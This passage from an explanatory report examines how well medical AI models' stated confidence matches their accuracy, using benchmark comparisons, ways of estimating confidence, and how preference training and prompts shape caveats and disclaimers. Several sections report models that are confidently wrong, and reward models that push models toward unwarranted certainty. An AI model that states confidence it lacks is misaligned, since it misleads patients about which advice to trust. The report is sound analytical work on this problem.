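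Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, which they asked to state its probabilities. Besides MetaMedQA, they used PubMedQA, which contains research questions about abstracts, and DiagnosisArena, which contains difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses each.

| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Answers at 90% or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
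| MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| MetaMedQA, Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| PubMedQA, Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| DiagnosisArena, Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |

GPT-6 Sol's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's appears to have done in Omar's test, though the questions and methods differ. Its stated percentages are still unreliable when taken literally. On MetaMedQA, answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right only 41% of the time.

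Jev has better ECE and AUROC than GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, and only 48 of its 346 errors came with a confidence of 90% or more. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the most confident half or so of each model's answers, about 94% were right for both models, so Jev's confident answers were not clearly safer to accept. GPT-6 Sol makes fewer errors overall, and although almost all its confidence figures are above 90%, the differences between them still help separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer can use those differences by choosing a cutoff from test results, but a patient who reads "93%" on the screen has no way to use them.

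Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. On DiagnosisArena, about one in four of Jev's answers at 90% confidence or more were wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in October 2026. On 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training exams, Jev's average confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy, and 98.5% of its answers at 90% or more were right. On 52 diagnostic cases, its average confidence was 66% but its accuracy was 50%. Two of its 13 answers at 90% or more were wrong. With so few answers, the true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%, but the drop in overall calibration is clearer. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy also fell, from 99.4% on the exam questions to 76.9% on the cases.

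The same confidence percentage can also correspond to different accuracy in different products. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 decision models on 1,273 US exam questions in October 2026. AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the error rate ranged from 1.7% for Jev to 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. Jev and another model, Solar Decide, both had an average confidence of about 98% in this group, but Jev was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. A screen that showed "98%" would be accurate for Jev but would hide Solar Decide's error rate of about one in nine.

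Freyer and colleagues also ran each decision model three times. Jev gave the same answer every time on 98% of the questions, but exactly the same probability for that answer on only 45%. The average change was about 1.5 percentage points, which rarely matters unless a product treats 89% and 91% differently.

For several leading general models, comparable calibration figures seem to be missing. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a triage benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, covers Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The models list up to five diagnoses with a probability for each and may flag one as dangerous, but the safety score uses only the flag. Among 900 synthetic patients, Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first, missed 1.9% of the serious cases and wrongly escalated 27.7% of the benign ones. These error rates don't measure calibration, because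 a model could make the same decisions with well-calibrated or badly calibrated probabilities.

### Radiology images and a human baseline

Doctors are not perfectly calibrated either. Comparing a model with clinicians on the same cases shows how far it falls short of current practice, and RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, does this. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the benchmark's 2026 results for 16 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and several open and medical models.

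Each model diagnosed 200 cases and rated its confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend to discourage guessing. Radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

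Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, almost level with the radiologists. The radiologists' larger lead on the main score therefore seems to come mostly from knowing which of their diagnoses to trust. Many open and medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

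Accuracy on these cases has risen quickly. When the first version of the test appeared in September 2025, the best model was right about 30% of the time. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). The lab chose complex cases for that version, so these percentages would not apply to ordinary X-rays.

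The scoring may also encourage overconfidence. If the reward and the penalty are equal at every confidence level, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets its highest expected score by reporting full confidence. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points at a stake of 10 points, but only 1 point at a stake of 5. Such a rule would discourage answers that are probably wrong, but unlike the Brier score, it would not reward accurately reporting 60% confidence.

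### How far new evidence should move a judgment

Confidence also has to change by the right amount as information arrives. Bayes' rule gives that amount:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common a finding is in people with the disease divided by how common it is in people without it. A patient with a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung has odds of 1 to 4. A finding that is twice as common in people with a clot doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. A finding that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should leave the estimate at 20%. A model that wrongly raised the odds by half for each of three such findings would arrive at 46%.

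The script concordance test, which medical schools use to assess reasoning, measures this kind of adjustment. The examinee reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become. The scale typically runs from −2 to +2, with 0 for no change. Because experienced clinicians often disagree about such cases, the score depends on how many members of an expert panel chose the same rating as the examinee.

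Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* summarizes a *NEJM AI* study that gave the test to language models available in 2025. The models did better than medical students but worse than residents and attending physicians. Models tuned for reasoning rarely chose 0 and tended toward the ends of the scale, so they often treated an irrelevant fact as important. Pittman names no individual models and gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. Agreement with a panel is also an imperfect standard, because the panel can be wrong. Still, the finding is relevant to chatbots because patients tend to include many details irrelevant to the diagnosis.

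### What multiple-choice tests leave out

A list of options makes diagnosis easier because the right answer is usually on it. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite results from DiagnosisArena, where OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, got 61.9% of cases right with four options and 31.1% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy with options could therefore be far too confident without them. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues describe an earlier test of ten systems on free-text rheumatology cases, in which every system's stated confidence exceeded its diagnostic accuracy.

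Exams also focus on the final answer. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which Marc Succi and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities while the case was still uncertain. A doctor may have to order tests or start treatment at that earlier stage, and settling on one diagnosis too soon can mean missing another.

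A correct choice may also rest on a mistaken reason. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) measures this on the Spanish specialty exam by counting the questions that a model answered correctly but where its reason for rejecting at least one wrong option contradicts a physician's commentary. Such an answer earns full marks, but the same faulty reason could lead to a wrong answer for another patient. The study also reports separate results for the 2025 exam, which took place after all four tested models were released. Older questions and their answers have circulated for years, so a model may be accurate and confident on them because it has seen them before.

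Exam questions differ from everyday use most in the number of claims per answer. An exam answer is a single choice, whereas a reply to a patient may contain ten statements about causes, doses, side effects and what to do next. If each statement is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Both figures are correct, but 95% applies to each statement and 60% to the whole reply, and the patient can't work out from either which statement to check.

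Averaging can make this worse. If nine statements are each 99% likely to be right and the tenth, a dose, is 40% likely, the average is 93%, but the chance that the whole reply is right is only about 37%. A single high figure on the invented simvastatin reply would have made its false claim about spacing the doses look more reliable.

One remedy is to give each statement its own confidence figure. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, which trains a model to write radiology reports with a confidence figure for each sentence or for the whole report. In a small evaluation, three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports. Under the stricter of two standards, a report was acceptable only if most raters accepted every sentence in it. ConRad's whole-report figures agreed with the raters' judgments better than a baseline model's did. This suggests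 that the method works, but 50 reports are too few to show how often it gives high confidence to a dangerous sentence.

Checking sentence-level confidence requires someone to judge whether each sentence is right, which is slow and sometimes debatable. Sentence-level confidence also cannot cover omissions, the most common kind of severe error in NOHARM. A system would need to estimate separately whether its advice is complete, and none of the calibration studies described here measured such an estimate.

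## Getting a more reliable confidence signal from the model

A developer can get a confidence figure for each answer by asking the model for one, computing one from its token probabilities, or comparing several of its answers to the same question. Other methods use questions with known answers to correct the figures or train the model. Most published tests used models from 2023 to 2025, so their results are better evidence about the methods than about any current product.

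### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt that tells the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the reply. A developer can also send the question and the model's answer in a second request and ask how certain the answer is.

In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues prompted nine models to state their confidence in their answers to 2,522 US licensing-exam questions (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). The stated confidence was typically above 80%, in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities did better on other medical questions in September 2026, so it may be worth asking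 newer models for their confidence.

More elaborate prompts help little. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that answer questions about medical images. Asking the models to reason step by step, or warning them of a penalty for wrong answers, did not consistently improve calibration. Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own confidence, helped somewhat.

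Correcting the figures afterwards worked much better. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the model's confidence on questions with known answers. If answers at 95% confidence are right 60% of the time, the curve changes 95% to roughly 60%. On open-ended questions, this cut the average calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. The AUROC did not change because the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that started at 95% still ranks above a right one that started at 90%.

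### Reading token probabilities

Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to the letter it chose, and compared it with the confidence the model stated. The token probability separated right from wrong answers better in all nine models, five of which appear here:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above the token cutoff | Right below it |
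|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

The figures in the last two columns are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose each cutoff on the same questions they used to test it. GPT-4o's best cutoff rounds to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 97% counted as doubtful.

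Token probabilities require almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. But they worked well in this test partly because one token, the letter, contained the whole answer. A written reply has hundreds of tokens, and most of them concern grammar and style. Multiplying their probabilities penalizes long replies, and averaging them can hide a doubtful dose, as it can with whole statements. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, a measure covering the model's whole output had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.84 for the letter alone.

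The figure is also easy to misread as the chance that a patient has a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* against equating next-word probability with pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of that chance before seeing a test result.

### Sampling several answers

Sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with the software picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and measuring how far the answers agree. Two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) address this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* with a method that groups the answers by meaning before measuring the spread, called semantic entropy.

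Suppose a developer asks a model ten times for the usual starting dose of methotrexate tablets in rheumatoid arthritis. The ten invented answers fall into three meanings:

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 mg once a week | "7.5 mg weekly"; "three 2.5 mg tablets every Monday" | 6 | 0.6 |
| 15 mg once a week | "15 mg once weekly"; "15 mg, one day a week" | 3 | 0.3 |
| 7.5 mg every day | "7.5 mg daily" | 1 | 0.1 |

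The simplest score is the share of the largest group, 60%. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

SE = −Σ p × ln(p) = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all mean different things. A developer might hold back any answer that scores above 0.7 and send it to a pharmacist.

The score ignores how dangerous each meaning is. Both weekly doses are common starting doses, and the disagreement between them accounts for most of the 0.90. The daily dose can kill, but it adds only 0.23. If nine of the ten answers had given the daily dose and one a weekly dose, the score would have been 0.33 and the model would have looked more certain.

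To form the groups, a language model checks each pair of answers and puts them together only if each implies the other. A strict check can separate answers that agree on the point that matters. For example, "7.5 mg weekly, with folic acid" implies "7.5 mg weekly," but not the reverse, so the two might count as different meanings and raise the score even though the dose is the same. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

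The full version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. A "discrete" version only counts answers, as in the example, and performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023, and only one of the five question sets was about the life sciences.

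For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split a paragraph into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and measured how far these agreed with the original claim. This could give each statement in a medical reply its own score, which the reader of the invented simvastatin reply lacked. However, they tested the method on 21 short biographies. Even with only one question per claim, a reply with ten claims would need 30 extra answers. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which looks for errors in clinical summaries, found no existing method designed for such summaries. For comparison, it adapted semantic entropy by having a model explain each sentence ten times.

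Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tried the discrete version on 706 radiology questions with images. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times and dropped questions whose entropy exceeded a cutoff. With the stricter cutoff, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. GPT-4.1 kept 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to about 68%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which does not match the paper's results for the two sets of images that make up the total.)

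Most of the questions that passed the filter were easy ones, such as what kind of scan the image showed. Agreement was least useful for the questions closest to a diagnosis, which asked what was abnormal in the image. Of these 125 questions, the filter kept 11 for GPT-4o, which got four of them right. It kept 31 for GPT-4.1, which got three right, a slightly lower share than before the filter.

The computation required depends on the length of the answers. In Byun and colleagues' tests, ten short answers to an open-ended question used 72 tokens in total, compared with 40 for one answer with a stated confidence. When the model reasoned before each of the ten answers, the total was 1,445. The requests can run at the same time, so the user does not have to wait ten times as long.

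### Differences between specialties and question types

An early clinical comparison tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Agreement among 15 answers was generally a better confidence signal than token probabilities or stated confidence. Nearly all the measures worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. GPT-4's best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. Patients often have several acceptable treatments, like the two weekly methotrexate doses, so answers can vary even when all of them are reasonable.

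In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) extended that comparison to ten open models and 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy again did best overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out its reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the average token probability. The 0.66 isn't directly comparable with Bentegeac and colleagues' results, because they read the probability of a single letter, whereas Testoni and Calixto averaged over a written answer. Grouping answers by meaning was also easier for Testoni and Calixto than it would be for a chatbot's developer. Each answer named one of four options, so they could group by option instead of judging whether two free-text answers meant the same thing.

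The signal's quality varied widely between subjects. GPT-4.1 got about 90% of the questions right in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but the AUROC of its semantic entropy was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. In speech-language pathology it was 0.50, no better than chance. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, was the most accurate of the ten on questions about procedures and operations, but its confidence on those questions was the least reliable of the models compared. A developer would need to test the signal separately for each kind of question the product will receive.

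Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal for models that write out their reasoning. They measured the length of the reasoning, counted its self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait," and fitted a formula to these measurements on 40% of the questions given to the model. On the other 60%, the AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for another reasoning model, s1.1-32B. This method takes less computation because it needs one answer instead of ten, but it works only if the developer can see the reasoning.

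All these signals can miss a gap in what the patient has reported. A model may give the same diagnosis ten times because it fits the few symptoms reported so far, even though one more question would rule it out. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 confidence methods by revealing each case in stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full history. No family of methods did consistently well. Stated confidence did comparatively well on some doctor–patient dialogues, but on exam cases it did clearly worse than token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers.

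Their own method, MedConf, retrieves a description of the suspected disease and has the model mark which of its symptoms the patient has, lacks or has not mentioned. It then combines these marks into a weighted score. On one set of simulated dialogues, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. The unmentioned symptoms also show a clinician why confidence is low and what to ask the patient.

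### Comparing different models

A developer can also ask several models once each, instead of asking one model ten times, and group their answers in the same way. This needs only the models' text answers, but it means paying several companies and possibly sending patient information to all of them.

The benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If half of each model's errors come from a misconception they share, both are wrong on at least 5%, and they may well give the same wrong answer to those questions. Some overlap is likely because models learn from much of the same public text. But in NOHARM, review by a different model reduced potential harm more than self-review did, so the overlap is not complete.

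### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer starts with *n* calibration questions with known answers and gives each right answer a misfit score, such as 1 minus the share of sampled answers that agree with it. For 90% coverage, the cutoff for including an answer in the set is the score in position ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉, sorted from lowest to highest. With 99 questions, the cutoff is the 90th score.

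For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. In the methotrexate example, the three meanings have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A cutoff of 0.75 would return both weekly doses and leave out the daily one. A cutoff of 0.95 would return all three, and the size of the set would indicate that the model was uncertain.

The guarantee assumes that the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Calibrating on exam questions and then using the model on patients' messages would break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it can hide poor results on drug doses, just as good average calibration can. A set built from sampled answers cannot contain the right answer if that answer was never sampled.

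Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% coverage with three large models, using 20 sampled answers per question. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18 answers per set. OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% with an average of 1.40 answers, but only 86.2% in infectious diseases. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 1.08 answers, and its sets were too small to reach the target, covering only 85.5%. Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and poor transfer from the calibration questions to the test questions.

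### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A developer with access to the model itself can train it to state its confidence more accurately. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, did this with two small open models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each model answered four versions of every question, ten times each. The versions combined either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or substitutes. If seven of the ten answers to a version were right, the training pushed the model's stated confidence toward 70%.

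The training also rewarded the model for lowering its confidence when its accuracy fell because the image was removed. A model that is as confident about a black rectangle as about an X-ray evidently isn't relying on the image. Two other terms kept the confidence from jumping to 0 or 100% without good reason and kept the answers from changing too much during training.

These are the results for one of the models, MedGemma-4B, before and after training on questions from OmniMedVQA:

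| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On new questions from the training source, the trained model's confidence scores separated right from wrong answers very well, although its ECE got slightly worse. The scores were much less able to do this on the other two tests. On MedXpertQA, the hardest, the model reported lower confidence overall, but its scores still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. None of the other methods in the study achieved this either.

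Models can also be trained to recognize diagnostic uncertainty in a patient's record. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports that models without this training recognized such uncertainty in hospital records with at most 5.7% accuracy, while trained models reached 59% to 66%.

### What a company's interface allows

Many developers of medical products do not run the model themselves. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, which rules out some of these methods:

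| Method | What it needs | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words or one more request |
| Agreement, discrete semantic entropy | Text only | Usually 10 to 20 answers, plus grouping |
| Different models | Text from several companies | One answer per model, plus grouping |
| Conformal prediction on sampled answers | Text and questions with known answers | About 20 answers |
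| Platt scaling | Any confidence score and questions with known answers | Almost none |
| Token probability, full semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none for the first, about 10 answers for the second |
| Calibration training as Senoglu and colleagues did it | The model itself and questions with known answers | None after training |

Of the 27 methods in Ren and colleagues' comparison, 11 work from text alone and 16 need token probabilities or other internal values. Not all companies supply token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in May 2024. Companies also change what they supply. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests but did by the time they published.

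A patient using a chat window has even fewer options. They can ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, or ask the same question in several new conversations and compare the answers. Repeating the question in one conversation is a weaker check, because the first answer is part of the input for the second.

### When the model repeats something false

Sampling reveals errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes named the right mutation as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named a similar, incorrect one. But if a model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer every time. Spacing doses several hours apart is good advice for some pairs of drugs, such as levothyroxine and calcium tablets. A model that has wrongly extended this advice to simvastatin and clarithromycin could repeat it in all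 ten answers, and the semantic entropy would then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address systematic errors of this kind.

Consistent wrong answers are common in some tests. Byun and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 95% confidence but only 65% accuracy. The smallest model in the same family averaged 86% confidence and 56% accuracy, so the larger model was more accurate but no less overconfident. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested seven sets of general questions and documents, and found that every sample had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the set. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 12% for a small Llama model, but it counted only cases in which all ten outputs were identical.

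Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 medical questions to provoke this failure. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually points to a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. They asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, compared with 66% for five physicians. Its confidence, estimated from how often its answers agreed, was higher than its accuracy.

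Token probabilities sometimes indicate uncertainty even when sampled answers agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* examined questions where every sample had the same meaning. In six of the seven sets, token probabilities typically indicated more uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones, though with a large overlap. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two small models had given a probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement among ten samples was almost useless for finding errors, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. The spread of probability over all the other possible tokens did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but measuring it requires the model's full list of probabilities.

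Training with known answers can in principle correct a learned falsehood, because the confidence target is the share of the model's answers that are right, not the share that agree. A model that gives the same wrong dose ten times gets a target of zero. However, the developer must already have a question that exposes the mistake, and Senoglu and colleagues' results suggest that the correction may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

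## How cautious wording enters an answer and how it drops out

A developer may have a good confidence signal for an answer, but most patients see only the wording. An answer can contain "I'm not sure", "ask your pharmacist" or "I'm an AI, not a doctor" for reasons that have little to do with its chance of being wrong. The model's training text, the ratings that shaped it afterwards, the developer's instructions, and the page or app around the answer can each add such phrases or remove them.

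### Training text and preference ratings

A model first learns cautious phrases by imitating its training text. Drug leaflets include advice to ask a pharmacist, research abstracts use "may" when describing a treatment's benefits, and people on health forums write "I'm not a doctor, but". The model tends to reproduce each phrase in the settings where it usually appears. A question written like a forum post may therefore prompt a forum-style caution, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

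Fine-tuning on human preferences then changes how often these phrases appear. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It scores each answer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. If the reward model gives low scores to expressions of doubt, the language model will express doubt less often, even when it is justified.

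Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model with questions about capital cities, using only an opening phrase as each answer. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty scored 0.82, and those expressing doubt, such as "I'm not certain, but maybe", scored −1.86. Because the phrases named no city, differences in correctness cannot explain the gaps between these scores.

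Reward models of this type usually turn a gap in scores into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_A − score_B))

The plain and doubtful averages differ by 5.89, which corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain wording. The human ratings behind the reward model were much less one-sided, with expressions of doubt appearing in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty.

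Neither result is conclusive. The raters may have rejected some answers that expressed doubt because they were worse in other ways, and an answer that stops after its opening phrase is unusual input for a reward model. Together, though, the results suggest that a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the reward model that stands in for them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of the same models before and after this training. The GPT-3 versions without it expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version with it expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 showed the same pattern, although its two versions also differed in other fine-tuning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models when answers came with a numerical confidence score. All the reward models it tested favored high scores, some more strongly than others.

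*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on this kind of training, goes further, arguing that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a cautious, accurate one. That is plausible where raters can't check the facts, but the essay offers no new data. The experiments above used general questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so they show how the bias can arise but not how strong it is in a current medical product.

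Expert raters can push in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Among other faults, they look for responses that sound too confident, and the company turns their comments into grading criteria. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, explains uncertainty better than earlier models, but gives no separate figure for this.

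### Instructions and the screen

Developers can also change how cautious a model's answers are without retraining it, by adding instructions to the prompt. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested three models on questions about Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in children, under different prompts. Under one prompt, GPT-4o included a disclaimer or referral advice in 1.3% of its answers, Claude 3.5 in 6.7% and Gemini 1.5 in 20.0%. Under another, the figures were around 70% for all three. The models' medical knowledge was the same in both cases, so the share of cautious answers depends largely on the prompt and is a poor guide to how reliable the answers are.

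Removing some caution makes sense, because a caveat on every answer wastes the reader's time. Developers now treat surplus caveats as a fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" among the model's improvements. This comes from general safety tests on sensitive requests, so it doesn't show what happened to caveats about doses or diagnoses. But if graders penalize caveats without asking whether each one was justified, training will remove useful ones too.

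The last source of caution lies outside the model, in the disclaimers shown with an answer. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries shown above its search results. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports a Guardian investigation that found no disclaimer when users first saw medical advice in an overview. According to the Irish Examiner's version of the article, Google did not deny this, or that its disclaimers appear below the overview in smaller, lighter type. Google says the overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information.

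Moving the disclaimer to the top would make it harder to miss, but readers still couldn't use it to tell a dangerous summary from a correct one, because the same sentence would appear above both.

### Whether doubt in the text follows doubt in the model

An uncertainty marker helps the reader only if it appears more often on wrong statements than on right ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about drugs, of which 100 are wrong, and attaches doubt to 150 of them. There are two ways this might turn out:

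| | Wrong among the 150 doubtful statements | Wrong among the 850 plain statements |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt follows errors | 60 (40%) | 40 (4.7%) |
| Doubt is unrelated to errors | 15 (10%) | 85 (10%) |

In the first case, a reader who checks the doubtful statements finds most of the errors. In the second, the reader finds 15 of them with the same amount of checking. Cautious phrases are equally common in both models' answers, so counting them can't distinguish the models. A developer has to compare the phrases with the correct answers, or with a signal such as semantic entropy.

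The evidence is not encouraging, though much of it is old. Zhou and colleagues concluded that 2023 models were poor at matching their expressions of certainty and doubt to their accuracy. Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence, and their results suggest that the probabilities contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from the text.

Disclaimers may not be more common where advice is more often harmful. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies. Across these cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that could do harm. A patient could not have used the disclaimers to pick out the dangerous answers, though ten cases are too few to rule out a modest link.

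### Fewer disclaimers, frequent referrals

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models from different years included a disclaimer. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 in each of five areas, and 1,500 medical images (500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs). They submitted each item three times to every model that could handle it, all between February and April 2025, so the years in their results are the models' release years.

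For the written questions, the average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave none. The decline is clear, but its size depends on which models represent each year. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model for 2022. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, and if the nine models for that year count equally, it accounts for more than six of the 7.5 percentage points.

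The rates also varied by subject:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and drug interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Questions about medication safety and drug interactions had the lowest disclaimer rate, both in the oldest model and overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in about one in 300 of its answers to them, so the rate could hardly fall in later years. Its rate for mental health was more than 200 times as high. That gap more likely reflects training or developer policies that treated mental health as a sensitive subject than an equally large difference in how sure the model was about depression and drug interactions.

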